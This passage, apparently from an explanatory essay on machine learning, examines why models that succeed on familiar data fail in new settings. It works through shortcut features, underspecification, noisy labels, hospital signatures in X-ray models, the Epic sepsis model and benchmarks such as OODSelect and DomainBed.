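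Their theorem therefore compares the two distributions only on features that matter. Each input has n given features, such as the columns of a census table. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Let f be the true rule and h the learned one. The theorem assumes that both are k-sparse and that h is right on every training example. It also assumes that the features used by f or h, at most 2k in all, have the same joint distribution in the training data and the new data. Everything else about the inputs may change completely.

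The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the new data. For this, the number of training examples must be at least

C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the rules on k features. The proof rests on a simple point. How often h and f disagree depends only on the features they use, so if those features are distributed as before, the two rules disagree as often as before. Standard theory already guarantees that they rarely disagree on the training distribution.

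Nobody has to specify in advance which features matter. The term k log n accounts for the learner's search for them, and it is small for the same reason that picking from 10,000 candidates wasn't much harder than picking from 100. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n.

A second version allows partial overlap. Any kind of case, as described by the relevant features, that makes up at least ε of the new data must have been at least r times as common in training as in the new data. Suppose 40% of X-rays at a new hospital come from portable scanners, compared with 4% in training, and scanner type is a relevant feature. Then r is at most 0.1, and the training set has to be a little more than ten times as large. If the training data contain no portable X-rays, r is zero and no amount of training data is enough.

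### What fails without each premise

The training data and the new data need to overlap in more than the features that the true rule uses, as an example from Aaronson and colleagues shows. Let x₁ be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let x₂ be 1 if the top-left pixel is yellow and 0 if it is red. The true rule is x₁. Suppose the pixel is red in every training picture and yellow in every new one. A learner could adopt the rule "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1", which would be right on every training picture and wrong on every new one, because it agrees with x₁ only when the pixel is red.

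Overlap on each feature separately isn't enough either. At the zoo, cows and grass each appear in half the pictures, as in training, but they now rarely appear together. The joint distribution has changed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how a rule that identifies cows by grass will perform there.

Without sparsity, the theorem still holds but hardly ever applies. If a rule uses every feature, the old and new data must match on all of them, and a change of setting usually prevents that.

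A deeper problem arises if we don't assume the features are given, because sparsity depends on how people describe the inputs. In a language with "grue" as a basic feature, a rule about grue can be the sparse one. The problem also arises in neural networks, where the first layer often mixes the inputs. A rule that used one original feature may then depend on hundreds of mixed ones.

Aaronson and colleagues respond with a version for subspaces, which doesn't depend on a particular choice of features. The true rule may depend on any k directions in the input space, and the two distributions must match on the directions that f or h uses. This version needs much more data. For a broad family of such rules, the bound on the VC dimension contains k × n where the earlier formula had k log n. With five directions and 10,000 features, that term is 50,000 instead of 46.

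The family also has to exclude some strange rules, such as one that projects each input onto one direction and answers 1 if the result, rounded down, is odd. By tilting the direction slightly, a learner can make this rule fit any labels on any number of points, so its success on the training data is no evidence that it will succeed on new data. Networks with standard piecewise-linear units avoid this problem.

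The last extension drops the assumption that the learned rule makes no mistakes in training. The bound on new error becomes (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the class can achieve. The bound again includes Ben-David's λ, so target labels are needed again. Even the version without noise has a similar limitation. People can inspect the features that h uses and compare them on unlabelled data, but they can't check the features of the true rule unless they know what those are.

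Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment, using census data to predict who earns over $50,000. They trained linear models on about 65,000 Californians and tested them on about 16,000 other Californians and 59,000 Texans. A penalty controlled how many of 711 columns each model used. The accuracies here weigh both income groups equally:

| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
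|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns were almost equally accurate in California, but in Texas the larger model was more than nine points less accurate. The larger models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states, as the theory would suggest. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association and not a test of the theorem, because they compared columns one at a time and didn't know which ones the true rule uses. The number of columns may not be the main cause. Going from 102 to 604 columns lowered accuracy in Texas by only 1.4 points, while adding the last 98 lowered it by about eight. Weakening the penalty also allows larger weights, which could explain part of that drop.

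## Why can a feature succeed in every setting tried and then fail?

Suppose researchers compare two features for telling cows from camels. The core feature is some aspect of the animal's shape, and it agrees with the correct label on 80% of pictures in every setting. The shortcut is some aspect of the background. It agrees with the label more often in five settings but hardly ever in a sixth:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
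|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shortcut | 95% | 93% | 94% | 92% | 95% | 10% |

The shortcut averages 93.8% over the first five settings. A cautious researcher who compares only the worst results would also prefer it, by 92% to 80%. The shortcut also looks at least as stable. With 300 pictures per setting, sampling error would make the core feature's measured results vary slightly more, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points compared with 1.9 for the shortcut.

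Giving a model both features doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the two features disagree on about 24% of pictures in the first five settings, and the shortcut is right on 79% of those. The most accurate rule for these settings therefore goes with the shortcut whenever the two disagree, so the core feature never affects the answer. This rule is right 10% of the time in the sixth setting.

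The record is accurate for the five settings because the shortcut is the better guide there. But by the zero-failure formula, five successes are compatible with failure in up to 45% of settings, and the results don't indicate which settings those would be.

In this example, the shortcut is useful to a model because the core feature is wrong on one picture in five. Models also use shortcuts when the core feature alone would always be right, which is harder to explain.

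### Why training uses a shortcut it doesn't need

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this failure in tasks that should be easy. The core features identify the label perfectly, have the same distribution in every setting and allow a simple linear rule. Each task also has a shortcut feature, which has only two values, such as grass and sand, and sometimes points to the wrong label. In one task, the researchers sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and attached a shortcut to each picture. In every test picture, the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. The more closely the shortcut had matched the label in training, the less accurate a linear classifier was on the test.

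One cause is called a geometric skew. Given enough time, standard training of a linear classifier tends towards the max-margin rule, whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples. Most cows in training stand on grass, and a large group is likely to include some that are hard to recognise by shape. The few cows on sand are less likely to include one.

An invented example shows what follows. Each picture gets a shape score, positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background score of +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The hardest cow on grass has a shape score of only 0.2, while the hardest cow on sand has a score of 1. The camels mirror the cows. A boundary based on shape alone separates all the pictures but leaves a gap of only 0.2. The max-margin rule instead calculates

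1.67 × shape + 0.67 × background

and answers "cow" if the total is positive. It also gets every training picture right, with a gap of 0.56. But a cow on sand with a shape score of 0.2 gets 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the rule labels it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. A rule with a wider gap needs smaller weights. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the minority (cows on sand and camels on grass) by the core features, divided by the size needed to classify all the pictures that way. If the shortcut's values are +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin rule satisfies

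1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When the minority is tiny, r is close to zero. With r = 0.01, for example, the shortcut's weight w is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut changes a picture's score by at least 1.6. That is enough to flip the answer for the pictures nearest the boundary, which score +1 or −1. When the minority is as hard to classify as the whole, r is 1 and the shortcut gets no positive weight.

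The other cause, a statistical skew, comes from gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights in many small steps. At first, all pictures influence these steps about equally. If the shortcut and the core feature are on the same scale and the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of pictures, the first steps add 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the shortcut's weight for every 1 they add to the core feature's. Later steps would remove the shortcut's weight, but they shrink as the errors do. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, even without a geometric skew, the shortcut's influence relative to the core feature's falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the shortcut's relative influence after 1,000 steps doesn't halve until step 1,000,000.

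To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each training picture, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. This happened with both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

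Linear classifiers don't rely on the shortcut when these easy tasks have neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on real data to fail in other ways as well.

### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training a model twice with the same data and method often produces different weaknesses. The data and training method therefore don't fully determine which shortcuts a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and Duede cites it as a reason not to rely on a model's record alone.

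A standard model of an epidemic illustrates the idea. At first, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.4 and D is 5 and when β is 0.3 and D is 10, so early case counts can't distinguish the two cases. But at the peak, 15% of the population will be infected in the first case and 30% in the second.

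To test for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying only the final stage of training. They then tested all the copies on distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects photographed in unusual positions and places. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

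| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, heavily altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted how well it would do on the distorted pictures.

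The ObjectNet results are less alarming because accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point between copies, so testing any one copy would have been enough to estimate average accuracy. But two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Models can make similar numbers of mistakes on different pictures, which is how accuracy on the line (the close link between ID and OOD accuracy across models) can coexist with underspecification.

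D'Amour and colleagues also examined a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies trained with different seeds varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on all four familiar cameras, meaning their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well. Their calibration differed markedly on the new camera, though a hospital comparing them on its old cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

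Models that perform equally well can also differ in how much they rely on a particular shortcut. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, then further trained each copy 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To look for gender stereotypes, the researchers had each model rate how similar sentences about professions, such as "a doctor is walking", were to the same sentences about a man or a woman. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models relied on gender only slightly more, if at all, so the task didn't require strong reliance on it.

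D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model tested, not to its design or training method. A retrained model therefore needs a new track record on unfamiliar data, even when the code, the training data and the in-distribution score stay the same.

### Fitting wrong labels

In the cases so far, models with equally good ID results differ on other data. Teney and colleagues found that models with better ID results are sometimes systematically worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces one form of this reversal to wrong labels in the training data. Large networks can often fit every training label, including the wrong ones. To fit a cow mislabelled as a camel, a network has to use some detail that distinguishes this picture from correctly labelled cows, such as a pattern of pixels in a corner. The paper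 calls details unrelated to the label nuisance features. Relying on nuisance features may do little harm on familiar data but much more when those features change.

They prove this for linear classifiers under three conditions:

- The classifier gives each of k nuisance features a weight of at least τ and at most M in size.
- The shift in the data moves these features, on a weighted average, by at least γ in the direction that lowers the classifier's score.
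- No example scores higher than C, and C is at most τγk, so the total push can outweigh any score.

If the features' random movements are independent, with a spread of σ, the chance that the shift makes a positive score negative (or zero) is at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

Suppose all the weights are 0.1, γ is 0.3, and σ and C are both 1. With 50 nuisance features, the chance of an error is at least 22%. With 100, it is at least 86%, because the small pushes add up while their random variations partly cancel. These figures apply only when the shift pushes scores toward the wrong class. A shift that turns positive scores negative leaves correct negative scores correct, so with balanced classes accuracy would fall to about 50%, not to zero.

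In their main experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks to recognise what satellite images show. They built in a link between region and label and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The relation was positive when the networks were trained without corrupted labels. It was positive but weaker when networks trained with corrupted labels didn't fit all of them, for instance because the researchers stopped training early. A similar experiment with coloured digits gave the usual positive relation when few labels were wrong and a negative one when many were.

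These experiments show that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common, because few useful datasets have so many wrong labels. More data does not fix the problem. In a simulation with wrong labels, enlarging the training set raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because at a fixed error rate a larger set has more wrong labels to fit.

### Features that never predicted the label

People searching for shortcuts usually look for features that predict the label in training, but even a feature unrelated to the label can cause a failure. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains this with ReLU neurons, a standard type that outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

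Suppose a neuron's output depends on shape, which is +0.5 for cows and −0.5 for camels, and on brightness, which is +0.5 in all training pictures. If the neuron adds the two, its output is 1 for cows and 0 for camels. Brightness doesn't help to separate the animals, but training still gives it weight because the neuron is active only for cows, so only cow pictures change its weights, and they are all bright. Camel pictures would otherwise push the brightness weight the other way. In a new setting with dark pictures, brightness is −0.5, so the neuron's output is 0 for cows as well as for camels, even though the animals haven't changed.

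Zhang and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks can fail in this way even when the core features predict the label perfectly and the background features are independent of it. Linear networks don't fail this way on the same task, because opposing weight updates cancel.

Their interest in this mechanism came from an experiment with CLIP and similar pretrained models, which are unusually robust to new data. They trained a new network of the same design to reproduce a pretrained model's representation of each training picture. They then trained linear probes on both representations and tested the probes on new kinds of data. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on ImageNet-based test sets they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary models and the originals. They did even worse on camera-trap pictures and on DomainNet,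 which includes several styles of image.

Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain this, since any shortcut in the original representation should harm the original and the copy alike. They also doubt that the originals did better only because their training data included pictures similar to the test ones, citing a study in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed such pictures. But the experiment doesn't establish that feature contamination is the cause, because many representations agree on the training pictures and differ on others, and the copies' training didn't distinguish between them. The result shows that a feature can closely match a trusted one on familiar data and still not merit the same trust on other data.

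Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar effect with photographs of cats and dogs. They tinted most of the training pictures blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted every test picture green, a network's accuracy dropped by at least 20 points. They explain the effect differently, by a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. In either case, an engineer who checked whether colour predicted the label would have found nothing wrong.

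### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

The pneumonia detector described earlier, which learned to recognise hospitals, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.931 on held-out patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

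The first figure was misleading even for the two training hospitals. Within Mount Sinai alone the AUC was 0.805, and within NIH alone it was 0.733. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34% of the Mount Sinai pictures but only 1% of the NIH ones. As a result, in roughly three-quarters of the pairs used to compute the combined AUC, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

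To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Each contained 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and had the same overall rate of pneumonia:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
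| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the worst internal record did best in Indiana. When the rates were equal, recognising the hospital did not help, and the internal result predicted the external one fairly well.

The failed feature is better described as anything in the image that identifies the hospital than as the metal token that technicians place beside the patient. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It could usually do so with near certainty from most small regions of the image, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used different makes of scanner and had different rates of pneumonia, so a model trained for just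 one hospital could still learn this kind of shortcut.

### Covid-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported highly accurate Covid-19 detectors for chest X-rays. The teams had tested these detectors on held-out images from the collections used in training. As in Vandenburgh's example, the positive and negative cases typically came from different sources, so a detector could classify the images perfectly by using any difference between the sources instead of signs of disease.

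In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a system that detects Covid-19 in X-rays. The positive training images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly taken from scientific publications, and the negative ones came from NIH. When they tested the system on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler models had a similar loss. The loss also remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19, so different standards for a positive label probably don't explain it.

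The researchers then changed individual features of the X-rays to see which ones mattered. X-rays carry markers showing left and right, and the style of marker differed between the two sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the detector's estimated odds of Covid-19 about a millionfold for the negative one and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive source, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

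The position of the patients also differed between positive and negative cases in the Spanish data, and in the same way. Some of the detector's remaining success in Spain may therefore have come from a shortcut that worked in both places. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the detector's performance, which goes a little further than their measurements, since they didn't calculate how much of the Spanish result depended on position. But a shared shortcut is a serious problem for track records, because success at a new hospital is weak evidence that the detector relies on the core feature if the same shortcut works there.

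Better data collection helps avoid some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models built to detect whether positive and negative X-rays differ in sharpness or contrast. The models detected such differences in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or the position of the patient.

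New data from the same hospital can be a new setting. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a Covid-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which extended almost a year later.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, built a model into its software to warn doctors which patients were at risk. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same weights. Independent evaluations, including one by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level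 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external tests.

Health systems often install learned models without testing them on their own patients, so a new installation could add to a model's entrenchment in Goodman's sense (how much it has been used to make predictions) without adding to its track record.

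An AUC measures the performance of the whole model, so it can't be used to tell which feature failed. But health records contain many features that could work in one hospital and not in another. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a model that predicts kidney injury and point out that the time of a blood test may depend on staffing and ward rounds as well as on the patient's condition. A night-time test would predict illness at a hospital where doctors order extra tests at night only for patients who worry them, but not at one that tests everyone at night.

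Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much better than the first version's, but results still varied widely between institutions, and many alerts were false. The paper recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

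Unlike the first version, the second is one that Epic's procedure trains on local data. Its results therefore describe the training procedure, as they do when researchers leave out one hospital at a time. They don't show that a model trained at one of the four health systems would work at another.

### When performance holds

A model sometimes still performs well at a new hospital. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.995 for a pneumonia detector and 0.984 in a second group of patients. The share of wrongly ranked pairs roughly tripled, from 0.5% to 1.7%, but stayed low. The task was easier than many in practice, since the model only had to distinguish pneumonia from normal lungs, not from other diseases. DeGrave and colleagues showed that a good external result doesn't establish that a model relies on the lungs.

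In Zech and colleagues' study, the models trained at a single hospital also did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospitals. The NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.725, and the Mount Sinai model's fell from 0.802 to 0.756. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a substantial loss. Each model did significantly worse at the other's hospital, where there were thousands of X-rays to compare.

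With the balanced training set, the gap between internal and external results almost disappeared, at 0.739 in the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. This result rests on the same 39 cases, but it is more convincing because there is a reason to expect it. The researchers had removed the difference in pneumonia rates that made the hospital's signature useful.

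## How can averages and the choice of test sets hide failures?

Zech and colleagues exposed the pneumonia detector's weakness by testing it on patients from Indiana. Sometimes researchers already have the data that would expose a failure, but report only one average for many different kinds of input. Suppose two models each put the same 1,000 new pictures into one of two classes. On 700 pictures, the shortcut from training still points to the right label, and on the other 300 it points to the wrong one. Model B relies on the shortcut much more than model A:

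| | Shortcut holds (700) | Shortcut reverses (300) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| Model B | 95% | 40% | 78.5% |

B gets 45 more pictures right than A overall, but on the 300 it does worse than a coin toss. If the shortcut reverses on a share p of the pictures, A's accuracy is 80 − 20p percent and B's is 95 − 55p percent, so B stays ahead until p reaches 3/7, or about 43%. At a hospital where the shortcut reverses for half of the patients, A would be right 70% of the time and B 67.5%.

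An average can also hide the same failure when many models are compared. Suppose the shortcut holds for 95% of the training distribution, so that A is 79% accurate in distribution (ID) and B about 92%. Other models rely on the shortcut more than A but less than B. As ID accuracy rises across the models, accuracy on all the new pictures rises from 74% to 78.5%, but accuracy on the 300 falls from 60% to 40%. Someone who saw only the results for all the new pictures would find "accuracy on the line", the close positive link between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy across models, and might conclude that the shortcut does no harm.

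### Searching for the hidden part

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden parts in standard test sets. Their method, OODSelect, doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcut is or to sort the examples into groups:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's ID accuracy on held-out examples.
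2. Run every model on the new data. Record the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each example, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Choose a number S and search for the S examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worst compared with the others.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The researchers instead give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

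correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. They repeat the search for many values of S and count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a real reversal.

They applied this to seven test sets. For the chest X-rays, they trained models on four public collections to say whether an X-ray shows anything abnormal, then tested them on a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the largest subset they found with a reversed relation:

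| New data | Examples | Correlation on all | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (LabelMe) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
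| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera-trap pictures, one new site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets can be much more extreme. On 30,000 of the X-rays, the correlation was −0.99.

The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions, but that claim is too strong for two of the rows, where the rank correlation is positive. For hospital 5, the largest subset with a rank correlation below −0.3 has 15,000 slides, about 10% of the set. For the sketches, the largest such subset has 20 pictures, and the researchers warn that the sketch subsets may be too small or noisy to be informative.

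A subset on which better models score lower can include many examples that make no difference, so better models may do worse on fewer than 77% of the X-rays. In an invented example with 10,000 pictures, the weaker of two models is 20 points ahead on 2,000 pictures, the two are equal on 5,000, and the stronger is 30 points ahead on 3,000. The stronger model leads by 5 points overall. Without the last 3,000 pictures, it trails by 5.7 points on the remaining 70%, although it is worse on only 20% of the full set. A correlation near −1 can also occur when the loss is small, because it measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far.

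### What the chosen examples have in common

The camera-trap pictures are the easiest to interpret. OODSelect tended to leave out pictures like those in the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, and to keep partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures taken at night. This is consistent with the model having learned to rely on something about daylight scenes.

The X-ray subset had about the same level of illness as the full set, with no abnormality in 39% of its patients, compared with 38%. But the subset differed significantly from the full set in sex, race and how often a medical device was visible. The share of patients with "Pleural Other", a category for conditions of the membrane around the lungs, was 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set. These two figures are hard to believe, because only 62% of all the patients had any abnormality, so nearly every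 patient with an abnormality would have had this particular kind. Even if the figures are right, a doctor couldn't use a difference of seven points to tell which patients the model will fail.

Most of the other test sets come with no such information about their examples, so Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models caption the pictures and suggest what distinguished the chosen ones. For the camera traps, the models plausibly suggested frost, motion blur and glare. But one suggestion for the everyday photographs was that they were X-rays. The researchers conclude that this approach isn't reliable yet, and add that people may be unable to see or name some of the features.

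They also compared separately selected subsets of different sizes and found more overlap than random selection would produce. This shows that the search keeps finding the same examples, but not that those examples share a property anyone could use to recognise new ones.

### Could the search have created the pattern?

A search through thousands of examples can find a subset with almost any property. Even if every answer were random, the models with low ID accuracy would happen to do better on some pictures, and collecting those pictures would produce a strong negative correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

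Salaudeen and colleagues mainly guarded against chance results by testing the chosen examples on different models. They used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose among versions of the search and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. Lucky answers from the first group would not recur in the last. In a stricter check on the X-rays, they kept whole families of models apart, for example selecting with one kind of network and testing with another. The reversal weakened but didn't disappear.

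Other comparisons rule out simpler explanations. Random subsets of the X-rays had a correlation of about 0.85 for most subset sizes, so using fewer pictures isn't enough to reverse the relation. Choosing pictures that look unlike the training data isn't enough either, because the correlation was often positive for those that CLIP placed furthest from that data. For the examples that the largest number of models got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, although it was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose.

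They take this last comparison as evidence that wrong labels in the test data aren't responsible, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled abnormal. A model that correctly classifies 90% of healthy patients will agree with the wrong label only 10% of the time, while one that correctly classifies 60% will agree 40% of the time. The better model scores worse on mislabelled X-rays, and other good models will too, so testing new models can't reveal the problem. The hardest examples can't reveal it either, because nearly every model gets them wrong, which leaves few differences between models to correlate with anything.

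Results from models that match pictures with text count against this explanation, though not decisively. Without any training on these tasks, such models had positive correlations on the chosen subsets, from 0.62 for the everyday photographs to 1.00 for the tissue slides. If most of the chosen examples had wrong labels, the better models should have done worse on them too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are immune to shortcuts. The "familiar" data were as new to these models as the rest, or perhaps the models had seen both in training. The chosen examples therefore mislead models trained on particular data, and different examples may mislead another team's model.

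All of these checks use new models on the same examples. Nobody has yet tested whether new pictures of the same kind, such as infrared bobcats, also reverse the relation. That result would be more useful to someone about to install cameras at a new site.

### Tests in which the shortcut never fails

OODSelect can only find a failure that the test set contains. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading test sets don't, as a whole, challenge shortcuts. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the new data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization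 Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition informally. Outside the training distribution, the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse or become weak enough compared with the noise.

A small invented calculation shows how weak is weak enough. A model receives two independent scores for each picture. The core score points towards the right label by 1 unit on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. In training, the shortcut score behaves in the same way, so the best rule simply adds the two. If the shortcut's average signal in a new setting is s, that rule is right with probability Φ((1 + s)/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A rule that uses only the core score is always right with probability Φ(1):

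| Shortcut's signal, s | Core score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 50.0% |

When s is 0.7, the model with the shortcut loses 3.6 points, so the new setting looks like a real test. But the shortcut still helps, and researchers who compare models there will prefer the one that uses it. The model that relies on the core feature does better only when s is below 0.41, where the shortcut has lost more than half of its signal but hasn't necessarily reversed.

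*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model that researchers trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who haven't been treated. Testing it on archived X-rays from more hospitals might not expose this failure, because doctors everywhere insert the tube after the diagnosis, and the model could succeed at each hospital by detecting it.

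Salaudeen and colleagues checked image datasets from two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that many showed accuracy on the line and were therefore misspecified. This may explain a puzzling earlier result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed as a suite of seven datasets, compared nine training methods, including several designed to make models work in new settings, and found that careful ordinary training matched the best results. The special methods may not work, or methods for removing shortcuts may have had nothing to gain because using shortcuts rarely lowered a model's score on these tests.

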